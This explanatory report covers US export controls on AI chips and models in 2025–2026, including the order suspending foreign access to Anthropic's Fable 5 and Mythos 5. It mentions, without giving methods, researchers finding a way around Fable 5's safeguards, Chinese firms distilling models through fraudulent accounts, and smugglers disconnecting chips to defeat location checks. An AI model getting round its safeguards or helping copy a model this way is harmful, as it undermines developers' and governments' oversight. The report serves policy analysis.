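One way to check a chip is to count its transistors, which is much easier to verify than its speed. The foundry multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds up the totals for all the dies in the package. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million per square millimetre, so a single die reaches the basic limit of 30 billion transistors at about 330 square millimetres. The Ascend die is roughly twice that size. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

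In November 2026 BIS removed some of these options for designers in certain countries. The table follows the account in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times (2026). The last column applies to designers located in a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or in one of the five newly listed countries, and to designers whose ultimate parent is based in any of these countries.

| Who vouches for the chip | Other designers | Designers linked to the listed countries |
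|---|---|---|
| The designer, if BIS has approved or authorised it | Accepted | Accepted |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip and counts the transistors | Accepted | No longer accepted |
| A packaging company approved by BIS that counts the transistors | Accepted | No longer accepted |

BIS named 33 approved designers in January 2025, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Designers based in Taiwan or in certain groups of partner countries could temporarily qualify as "authorised" instead, as long as they gave the foundry information about themselves to pass on to BIS. None of the five newly listed countries is in those groups. Under the 2025 criteria, a start-up based in Singapore would therefore need full approval from an interagency committee, or its foundry would need a licence.

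According to Electronic Times, the change is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and splitting an AI chip into pieces that each fall below the transistor limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

The change could also affect chips that have little to do with AI data centres. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, launched a phone processor in 2025 with 19 billion transistors, far below the limit. A foundry or an approved packaging company could previously vouch for a chip like that. A Chinese company cannot become an approved designer, so the foundry now appears to need a licence. If BIS refuses licences for such chips, the rule will become a much broader restriction on Chinese chip design. Electronic Times also expects a loss of business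 in South Korea, which has six of the 24 packaging companies that BIS approved in 2025.

BIS may not have actively enforced the original rule. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a member of the House has called on the government to enforce it.

### The affiliates rule and the truce with China

The Entity List restricts companies by name, so a listed company can set up a new subsidiary and buy through it until BIS notices. In September 2025 BIS tried to end this with the affiliates rule. A company automatically came under the same restrictions as its listed owners if they held at least 50 per cent of it, directly or indirectly (Federal Register, 2025). BIS added the stakes together, so the rule covered a company owned 30 per cent by one listed firm and 20 per cent by another.

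The rule saved BIS from having to find and list each subsidiary. Exporters instead had to trace the owners of foreign customers through records that are often incomplete. A listed company could still keep a subsidiary outside the rule by cutting its stake to 49 per cent or selling the business to a friendly buyer, as Huawei did with Honor.

China objected strongly, and BIS suspended the rule after only six weeks under the trade truce that followed the Trump–Xi meeting in South Korea. The suspension runs from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. As part of the truce, China also suspended its new controls on rare earths. BIS estimated that suspending the rule would save companies 245 licence applications over the year. That is a small number for such a contentious rule, but it excludes sales that exporters would have abandoned without applying.

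The rule stayed suspended when the year ended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. China matched this by suspending its export restrictions on 16 US entities for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents the American extension as part of the truce. As a result of the extension, a listed company's unlisted subsidiary could still buy many American goods without a licence in early December. This matters less for advanced chips, because the separate rule on Chinese parent companies still applies.

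### The staff and budget of BIS

BIS has few people for this work. Under the first Trump administration, it had a little over 400 staff, and its annual budget rose from about $114 million to $133 million. Under the Biden administration, it had between 500 and 600 staff, and its budget reached $191 million in 2023 and then stopped growing. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, complained that the budget was about the price of a few fighter jets.

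The second Trump administration asked Congress for $303 million for 2026, with most of the increase intended for enforcement. Congress provided about $235 million, a rise of nearly a quarter but less than an eighth of what Megaspeed reportedly spent on Nvidia products in two years.

BIS's staff shortage is worst abroad. Grunewald and Fist wrote in 2025 that BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. One person cannot regularly visit dozens of data centres, let alone open the servers to check that they are real. Under the remote access rule, BIS must now also process licences for five more countries and judge which data centres serve Chinese customers. More money would help, but agents take time to train and need the host government's permission for each inspection.

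### Chips that report their location

Some members of Congress want location checks on the chips themselves to replace part of the inspectors' work. The Chip Security Act, which the Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, starting within six months of the bill becoming law. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved to an unauthorised place or tampered with. Members of both parties introduced a version in the House. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026 and, like other pending chip bills, will lapse when this Congress ends.

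The simplest method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so no signal can make the round trip in less than 17 milliseconds. If a server in Singapore gets a correctly signed reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen. It could well be just across the border in Johor, where its owner says it is. Relaying the signal can only add delay, which makes the chip look further away.

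This would have helped in the New York case, since a dummy server has no key and cannot reply. It would also help BIS's few inspectors decide where to look first. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had already developed optional location software, so the idea is technically realistic for at least its newer chips.

Nvidia has opposed making such features compulsory, arguing that hidden controls in a chip would give hackers a target and make foreign customers distrust American products. The concern about distrust is real, since Chinese regulators cited American proposals for tracking when they summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025. The hacking argument is much stronger against a remote off switch, which an attacker could use to shut down a hospital's computers, than against a chip that only signs a number, which gives an attacker far less to exploit.

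Smugglers can block a location check by disconnecting the chips from the internet. BIS would know that the chips had stopped responding, but chips that had broken down or that a bank kept on a closed network for security might also fail to respond, so someone would still have to visit. A location check also does not cover the many chips already sold without one, and it cannot show who is renting a chip that is where it should be. It would not have stopped Sophgo's order either, because Huawei had no reason to put an American tracking system in its own processor.

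Because of those limits, location checks are a poor substitute for inspectors, and inspectors should have better information. Requiring chips to answer location checks with a signed reply, without giving anyone the power to switch them off, would address most of the security objection and make large diversions much harder to hide.

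## Export controls on AI models and on foreign users' access to them

Chip controls slow foreign developers that want to build advanced models, but they do not stop foreigners from copying the weights of a finished American model or paying to use it through the developer's website.

The Biden administration wrote a general rule on sending the weights of the most advanced models abroad, but did not restrict use of those models over the internet. The second Trump administration ordered one company, Anthropic, to keep every foreign national from using two of its models, and withdrew the order 18 days later. BIS never enforced the rule on weights, so the order to Anthropic was the first use of export controls to cut off access to an AI model, as the law professor Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

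### The Biden administration's control on model weights

In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS added model weights to the control list as ECCN 4E091. The entry covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. A cluster of 29,000 H100s would take about 100 days to reach that threshold at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, a realistic rate for a large training run.

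BIS wanted to control the most capable models, but capability is hard to define in a regulation. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), BIS settled on the computing power used in training as "a reasonable proxy". Developers can calculate this number, and so tell whether they will need licences, before training starts. But the proxy is rough. DeepSeek's V3 performed well after training usually estimated at about 3 × 10^24 operations, 3 per cent of the threshold.

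The control exempted weights published for anyone to download and closed models less powerful than the best published one. BIS would gain little by withholding a model from China if Chinese developers could download a better one for free. If a published model had been more powerful than every closed one, the control would have covered no models.

Because published weights were exempt, an American developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in India, but not to post them online, where anyone, including the Chinese military, could download them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that nobody can contain weights after publication. The EAR also exclude published information, partly to protect free speech, so BIS would have had to break with a long-standing principle to control open models.

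BIS required a licence to export closed weights above the threshold to any destination. It presumed approval for the 18 favoured partners and denial everywhere else, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. This was stricter than its treatment of chips. Indian buyers could have expected licences for nearly 50,000 H100s but a refusal for even one controlled model. Gibson Dunn attributes the difference to the risk of evasion, since anyone who has copied the weights can send them anywhere in the world at once.

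A licence exception let companies from the United States and the favoured countries keep controlled model weights in their own data centres in other countries, except Macau and those under arms embargoes, if the data centres were secure enough. An American cloud company could therefore have run a controlled model in Brazil for Brazilian customers, but could not have given them the weights.

To prevent theft, BIS (2025) required companies to store the weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them. If a thief could have copied all the weights through a connection within six months, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow set of functions, such as answering prompts. For a model with a trillion weights of one byte each, the restriction applied to any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes per second.

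BIS also wrote a foreign direct product rule for model weights. If a French company trained a large closed model in France on Nvidia chips, the model would have become subject to US export law, and the company might have needed US permission to send it to Poland. The law firm Gibson Dunn called the rule's scope "breathtaking" and doubted that foreign developers would learn that it applied to them or comply with it.

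BIS told the data centres it approved that it would bar them from offering models over the internet only if it imposed the same restriction on computers in the United States.

The remote access rule removed 4E091, the entry for model weights, in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. An American developer can now apparently send closed weights to an ordinary civilian company in India or even China, unless the rules on forbidden users and uses apply or BIS sends the developer a letter requiring a license. Developers have strong commercial reasons not to give away their weights, but US export law now adds few restrictions.

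### The launch and the order, 9 to 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block dangerous requests, such as those about hacking or biological weapons. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that protect software from attack. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

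The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

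The order still allowed American citizens and permanent residents to use the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone the same day. Its other models stayed available. Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

Just Security called the breadth of the June order unprecedented and contrasted it with the administration's earlier stance. In May 2025 Commerce had dropped the Diffusion Rule because it "would have stifled American innovation". That rule would have let programmers in Canada and Japan keep using every American model, but the June order treated them the same as programmers in Russia.

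### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said a company that both sides trusted had found a serious weakness that could help someone build a working cyber weapon. In Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and the administration turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

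The government had good reason to worry about gaps in the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with filters added. If the filters failed badly, a hostile intelligence service could use abilities that Anthropic had meant only for vetted defenders, and the government could not undo the damage by cutting off access later.

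Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that other public models could already do the same work. Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch, and none had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

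Anthropic also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect. It had therefore tried to make any failure narrow or hard to cause, and it monitored use to catch attackers quickly. The company said that if the government recalled every model with a flaw of this size, developers would have to stop releasing new models almost entirely.

Officials may have had another motive. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

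Hoefer identifies an underlying disagreement over whether a government should restrict only models that add to what an adversary could already do, or any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability. Anthropic relied on the first standard when it pointed to other models. BIS had built the same idea into 4E091 by exempting closed models weaker than the best open one. The argument for the second, stricter standard is that dangerous abilities spread irreversibly, so a government that waits for proof of added risk may act too late. The stricter standard is also easier to apply, because officials do not need to know what every other model can do.

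The reported flaw looks narrow based on the public evidence. In later tests, Anthropic found that many weaker models could produce the same results. But Anthropic published most of the public evidence, and the government has not released its own assessment.

The government's treatment of other developers is also hard to explain. If hacking abilities were enough to justify control, it should have restricted other models with similar abilities, but it reportedly had no plans to do so. Some observers suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Neither the label nor his reaction establishes the motive, and officials could reasonably have worried more about Fable 5 than about its competitors because Mythos 5 was its underlying model.

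### How the government lifted the order

The government eased the order in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations without a licence. The permission covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so Anthropic did not need to check each user's nationality. Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it was still working with the government to extend access to more American partners and to foreign ones.

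That day Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the two models no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick credited two weeks of joint work to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

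Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- to give selected agencies early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release;
- to tell the government quickly about serious failures of its safeguards and patterns of misuse, and to share its fixes for testing;
- to provide staff and a large amount of computing power for joint research;
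- to work with other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Some of these commitments continued work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. None of them specifically concerns foreigners, so the government had used a power over exports to get promises about how Anthropic tests and releases models for all users, including Americans. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process that applies the same rules to all leading developers. The administration's voluntary system for reviewing models before release, announced ten days before the order, had not yet produced such a process.

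### The legal basis of the order

Commerce did not publish its letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter. Commerce required a licence to send either model out of the country or to release it to a foreign national in the United States. It cited two provisions, neither of which fits the order well.

Section 744.22 of the EAR restricts exports that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Commerce did not say how Fable 5 would help those services, or why the order had to cover people from every other country. The section also lets BIS act against an unacceptable risk of diversion, which might explain the order's breadth, since a user in Canada could run queries for a Chinese agency. But an American user could do the same, and the order did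 not apply to Americans.

The other provision, ECRA's 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows the government to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, including by notifying a company that it needs a licence. It is not limited to particular countries, so it suits a worldwide order better. But it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes public comment, and it is unclear whether models like Fable 5 had gone through that process.

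Even if both citations were sound, they would give Commerce power only over exports, re-exports and transfers. Whether a foreigner who types a question into Fable 5 receives an export is a harder question, and the answer depends on whether the government is trying to control the model's weights, its outputs or access to it.

### Weights, outputs and access

Rozenshtein calls model weights the cleanest fit for export controls. A developer that sends a file of unpublished weights to a server in London has exported it. Letting a foreign engineer in California examine the file is probably a deemed export.

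The deemed export rule covers technology and source code (the instructions that programmers write and can read), but not object code, the translated version that a computer runs. Someone could argue that weights resemble object code, since they are long lists of numbers that people cannot read and computers process directly. When BIS created ECCN 4E091, it classified weights as technology, marked by the "E", rather than software, which has a "D". Now that the entry is gone, the question is more open than it was.

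A control on weights would not affect ordinary users, because they never receive the weights of Fable 5, which stay on servers. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government, and make it harder for American laboratories to hire from abroad.

The model's answers do reach users. The EAR define technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of controlled items, which include some tools for breaking into computers. Answers without such information could not be controlled exports. But if Fable 5 gave a user in Moscow unpublished instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, that answer could well be one.

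This theory supports controls on particular answers, so it could justify requiring Anthropic to filter out dangerous ones. A ban on all foreign use would make sense only if the filters did not work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they worked. Harvard Law Review adds that Commerce did not use this theory in its letter. The letter named the two models but did not specify any controlled items that their answers would help someone make.

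The order cut off access, which may fall outside the EAR. In 2009 BIS concluded that renting out computing power is a service the EAR does not cover, and using a model through a website looks similar. The user sends a prompt and gets back text, without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that the ability to access a technology is not a release, because potential access does not reveal anything. Harvard Law Review concludes that it would be "a considerable stretch" to treat a chat with Fable 5 as a release of the model. The House of Representatives seems to have shared this view, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access.

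| What the government might control | What a foreign user receives | Is it an export? | Does the exception for published material apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model itself | Yes if sent abroad; probably if shown to a foreign employee in the United States | Only if the developer has published them |
| Outputs | Particular answers | Sometimes, if an answer contains controlled technology | Yes, for answers that repeat public information |
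| Access | The ability to ask questions | Probably not under current rules | Disputed |

The EAR do not cover technology or software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Harvard Law Review suggests that this exception could apply to Anthropic's Fable 5, because anyone could sign up for it. Customers could pay to use the model but could not get a copy to share, which weakens the argument. It still works as a reply to Commerce, because if giving someone an account counts as handing over the software, then Anthropic had handed it to the general public. The exception would not help with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

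The government could have tried other laws. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services under emergency economic powers, which cover transactions as well as exports. But Congress has barred the government from using those powers to restrict "informational materials", which could include a model's answers. Commerce could also have revived 4E091, which remained in the regulations until November 2026. Doing so would have embarrassed an administration that had condemned the Diffusion Rule, and it would have controlled only model weights.

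Commerce had a reasonable case for controlling the weights and some of the models' answers, but a weak case for controlling access. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as extending the law to the "mere usage" of AI models. Congress could give BIS that power, but had not done so when the letter arrived.

### Copying a model through its answers

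Commerce's best reply is that a customer can gradually copy a model's abilities by using it. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer never gets the original weights, but its model comes to behave much like the original. If enough access lets a Chinese laboratory reproduce much of what Fable 5 can do, the government can argue that access amounts to a slow release of the technology.

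Anthropic itself provided evidence for this concern in February 2026, when it accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so much of the activity could have looked like normal use.

The legal argument still has a serious weakness. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from its object code, with great effort, but the law does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review argues that the mere possibility of distillation should not turn access into a release either. The comparison is less helpful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export, but those users receive no code from Fable 5.

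An order against all foreign nationals is also a poor way to stop distillation. Anthropic already did not offer its models in China before June, but the Chinese companies gained access through false accounts, and they could lie about nationality too. The order would cut off millions of foreign customers who have never tried to copy a model.

Developers can target distillation more directly by looking for suspicious patterns in questions, closing accounts and limiting how much each customer can ask. According to Hawley's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet*, Fable 5 redirects some requests that look like distillation attempts to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A copier then learns from the weaker model's answers, though honest researchers may sometimes get them too.

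US export rules do little to stop foreign companies from distilling American models. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS told approved data centres to secure their connections against attempts to extract a model, but it never enforced this requirement. The government could put such a company on the Entity List, which would make it harder for the company to buy American hardware. But if using a model is a service and not an export, the company could keep querying American models without breaching export law.

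### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and did not challenge it in court. On 23 June one of its customers, the American legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued the government over the order in the federal court in Washington (*Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States*). Legion's developers who work remotely from Canada had lost access to Fable 5, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

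Legion asked the court to strike down the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that no entry on the control list covers cloud access to a model, and that the order exceeded the powers Congress granted in ECRA and the emergency powers law. It also claimed that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its product around it. Legion stressed that Anthropic had acted only because of the government's threat, which matters because a plaintiff has to show that the defendant caused its loss.

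A week later the government withdrew the order. Federal courts decide only live disputes, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to rule on. Legion can reply that Commerce never admitted exceeding its powers and could send the same letter again. Courts sometimes continue with a case when the disputed conduct could resume, since a defendant could otherwise avoid any ruling by stopping before the court decides.

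Legion faces another obstacle because Congress exempted ECRA decisions from the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. It therefore has to show that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing the decision was unreasonable. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether access to a model is an export.

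### Foreign customers and allied countries

The order did not distinguish between allies and adversaries, so a British bank lost access on the same terms as a Russian one would have. Americans lost access too. As written, the order also covered staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards a few weeks earlier. The Diffusion Rule had offended allies by ranking them, but it would have given the 18 favoured countries some assurance of access to American models.

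Foreign companies had no warning of the shutdown, no right to be heard by BIS and no way to know how long the order would last, which gave them a reason not to depend on a single American model. One alternative is an open model that they can download and run themselves. Some of the best open models come from Chinese developers, and a US order would not disable copies that customers already hold. Rozenshtein argues that the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

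American companies with foreign staff have a similar problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal checks on users' nationality. To obey another such order without cutting off everyone, Anthropic would have to know each user's citizenship or residence status. A Texas hospital that buys access for its staff would need to tell Anthropic which of its doctors are foreign nationals, or block their access itself. These checks would make future orders less disruptive for Americans, which might make the government more willing to issue them.

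## Government review of models before release

The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 three days after its release, when companies around the world had already started using it. If officials examine a model before release, they can raise concerns before anyone depends on it. Such a review holds the model back from Americans too, so it is not an export control. But since June 2026 these reviews have affected which foreign companies and governments get new American models early, and how long everyone else abroad has to wait.

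### Reporting duties under the Biden administration

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to tell the Commerce Department when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold that BIS later used to control model weights. Developers had to report how they protected the weights from theft and the results of safety tests, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Companies with very large computing clusters, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, also had to report them. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry.

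Companies did not need government approval to release a model. A company could have reported alarming test results and released the model worldwide the next day. In September 2024 BIS proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Voluntary testing continued after the change of president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give a Commerce Department agency access to major new models before and after release. The department signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported.

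### Executive Order 14409

By then the White House was worried about Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking abilities Anthropic had announced in April. That spring it opposed Anthropic's plan to share the model with another 70 organisations. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed several agencies to design a voluntary review within 60 days. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out these steps:

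1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
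3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who will get the model early.

Many press accounts described this as a 30-day review before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and that the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long partners may have exclusive access. If a developer finished a model on 1 March and the government took its full 30 days, a British bank on the partner list would get the model at the end of the month, while a bank off the list could wait indefinitely.

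The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created one anyway, since he cited no statute that would allow it. The disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. Commerce therefore kept its powers under ECRA, and it used them against Anthropic ten days later.

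### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The next major release was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to release it to everyone, but on 26 June made it available only to a small group of customers. According to the company's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and officials asked it to start small. Sol is the most powerful of the three GPT-5.6 models.

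OpenAI gave the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. They describe the first users as customers the government had approved, but OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

OpenAI said Sol had not reached the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI conceded that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model.

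The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release all three models to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

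Unlike the order against Anthropic, the limits on GPT-5.6 did not depend on nationality. A software company had to wait 13 days whether it was in Ohio or Osaka. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including "global partners who need them". Its announcement did not name the partners, so outsiders could not tell how many were foreign.

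### The secret framework and the trusted partner list

The White House said it had finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Officials described it to invited companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account of its contents, based on several people briefed at that meeting. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, fewer employees can use it, and the developer keeps detailed logs of who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they plan to release.

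Open models are exempt, though officials told the industry they were considering including them, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. The exemption leaves a large gap if the aim is to control who abroad gets dangerous abilities, since anyone can download an open model.

The framework is supposed to identify the trusted partners, but the White House has not published a list. Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unanswered whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

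Who chooses the partners is also disputed. Anthropic used to decide who could join Project Glasswing, and OpenAI did the same for Daybreak, its own cybersecurity programme. In July CNBC reported, in an article republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the companies would now need explicit government approval for their partners. One of its anonymous sources said the White House would give this approval through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Under Trump's order, however, the clearinghouse only coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes, and developers are to "collaborate" with the government on choosing partners. The White House repeated to CNBC that decisions about releases rest with the companies.

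If CNBC's sources are right, a German bank that wants early access needs the agreement of both the developer and Washington. This could affect many organisations, because Anthropic had planned to extend Mythos to 150 more in over 15 countries. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in early July that the company was continuing this work with the administration. The same article quotes Omran Sharaf, a senior official in the UAE's foreign ministry, who wanted strategic partners to take part in the process rather than have controls imposed on them.

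### Early access for foreign governments and testers

The foreign organisation with the best-documented access is Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In April it published its results for Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Other foreign organisations have had less access or got it later.

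| Model | Known early or restricted access abroad |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The British institute tested it; Anthropic planned to offer it to British banks |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | The British institute tested it; the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received it in September |
| GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | Foreign members of the preview group, if any, not named |
| GPT-6 Astra (late summer 2026) | The British institute tested it before release |
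| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Not given to the British institute before launch |

In *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Anthropic planned to give British banks access to the model. EU officials were still negotiating for access to Mythos in July, though they already had GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work.

Mythos 5.1 was the first major model that a developer had kept from the British institute before launch, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations got access. British officials suspected that American companies were falling into line with the administration, but Anthropic did not explain its decision. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes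 that Anthropic had paused some outside hacking tests after a security failure during one of them. The pause is another possible reason, but it would not easily explain why American testers still got the model.

Three weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies".

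This order of events fits Executive Order 14409, which puts American officials ahead of "other trusted partners". But it can leave foreign testers with no time. Suppose a model is due for release on 31 March and both governments could start testing on 1 March. If the British have to wait while the Americans take the whole month, the developer must delay the release or skip the British tests. Skipping them could make the model less safe for Americans too. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said the British institute had more capacity overall than its American counterpart.

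The administration dropped the request in October. American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that the institute would keep its access, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the following month. There appears to be no public account of how the American review handled either model or whom it allowed to have early access.

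The September request probably had little legal force, because a model may not count as exported when foreign testers only query it. The request depended more on the companies' cooperation than on the law.

### Whether the review is a licensing system

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), Adam Conner makes the fullest case that the review is a licensing system in practice. Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article on the framework's open questions, argues that the administration now sets the standards for a new model and decides who gets it early and when the public can have it. He sees the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) similarly describes the voluntary review as backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

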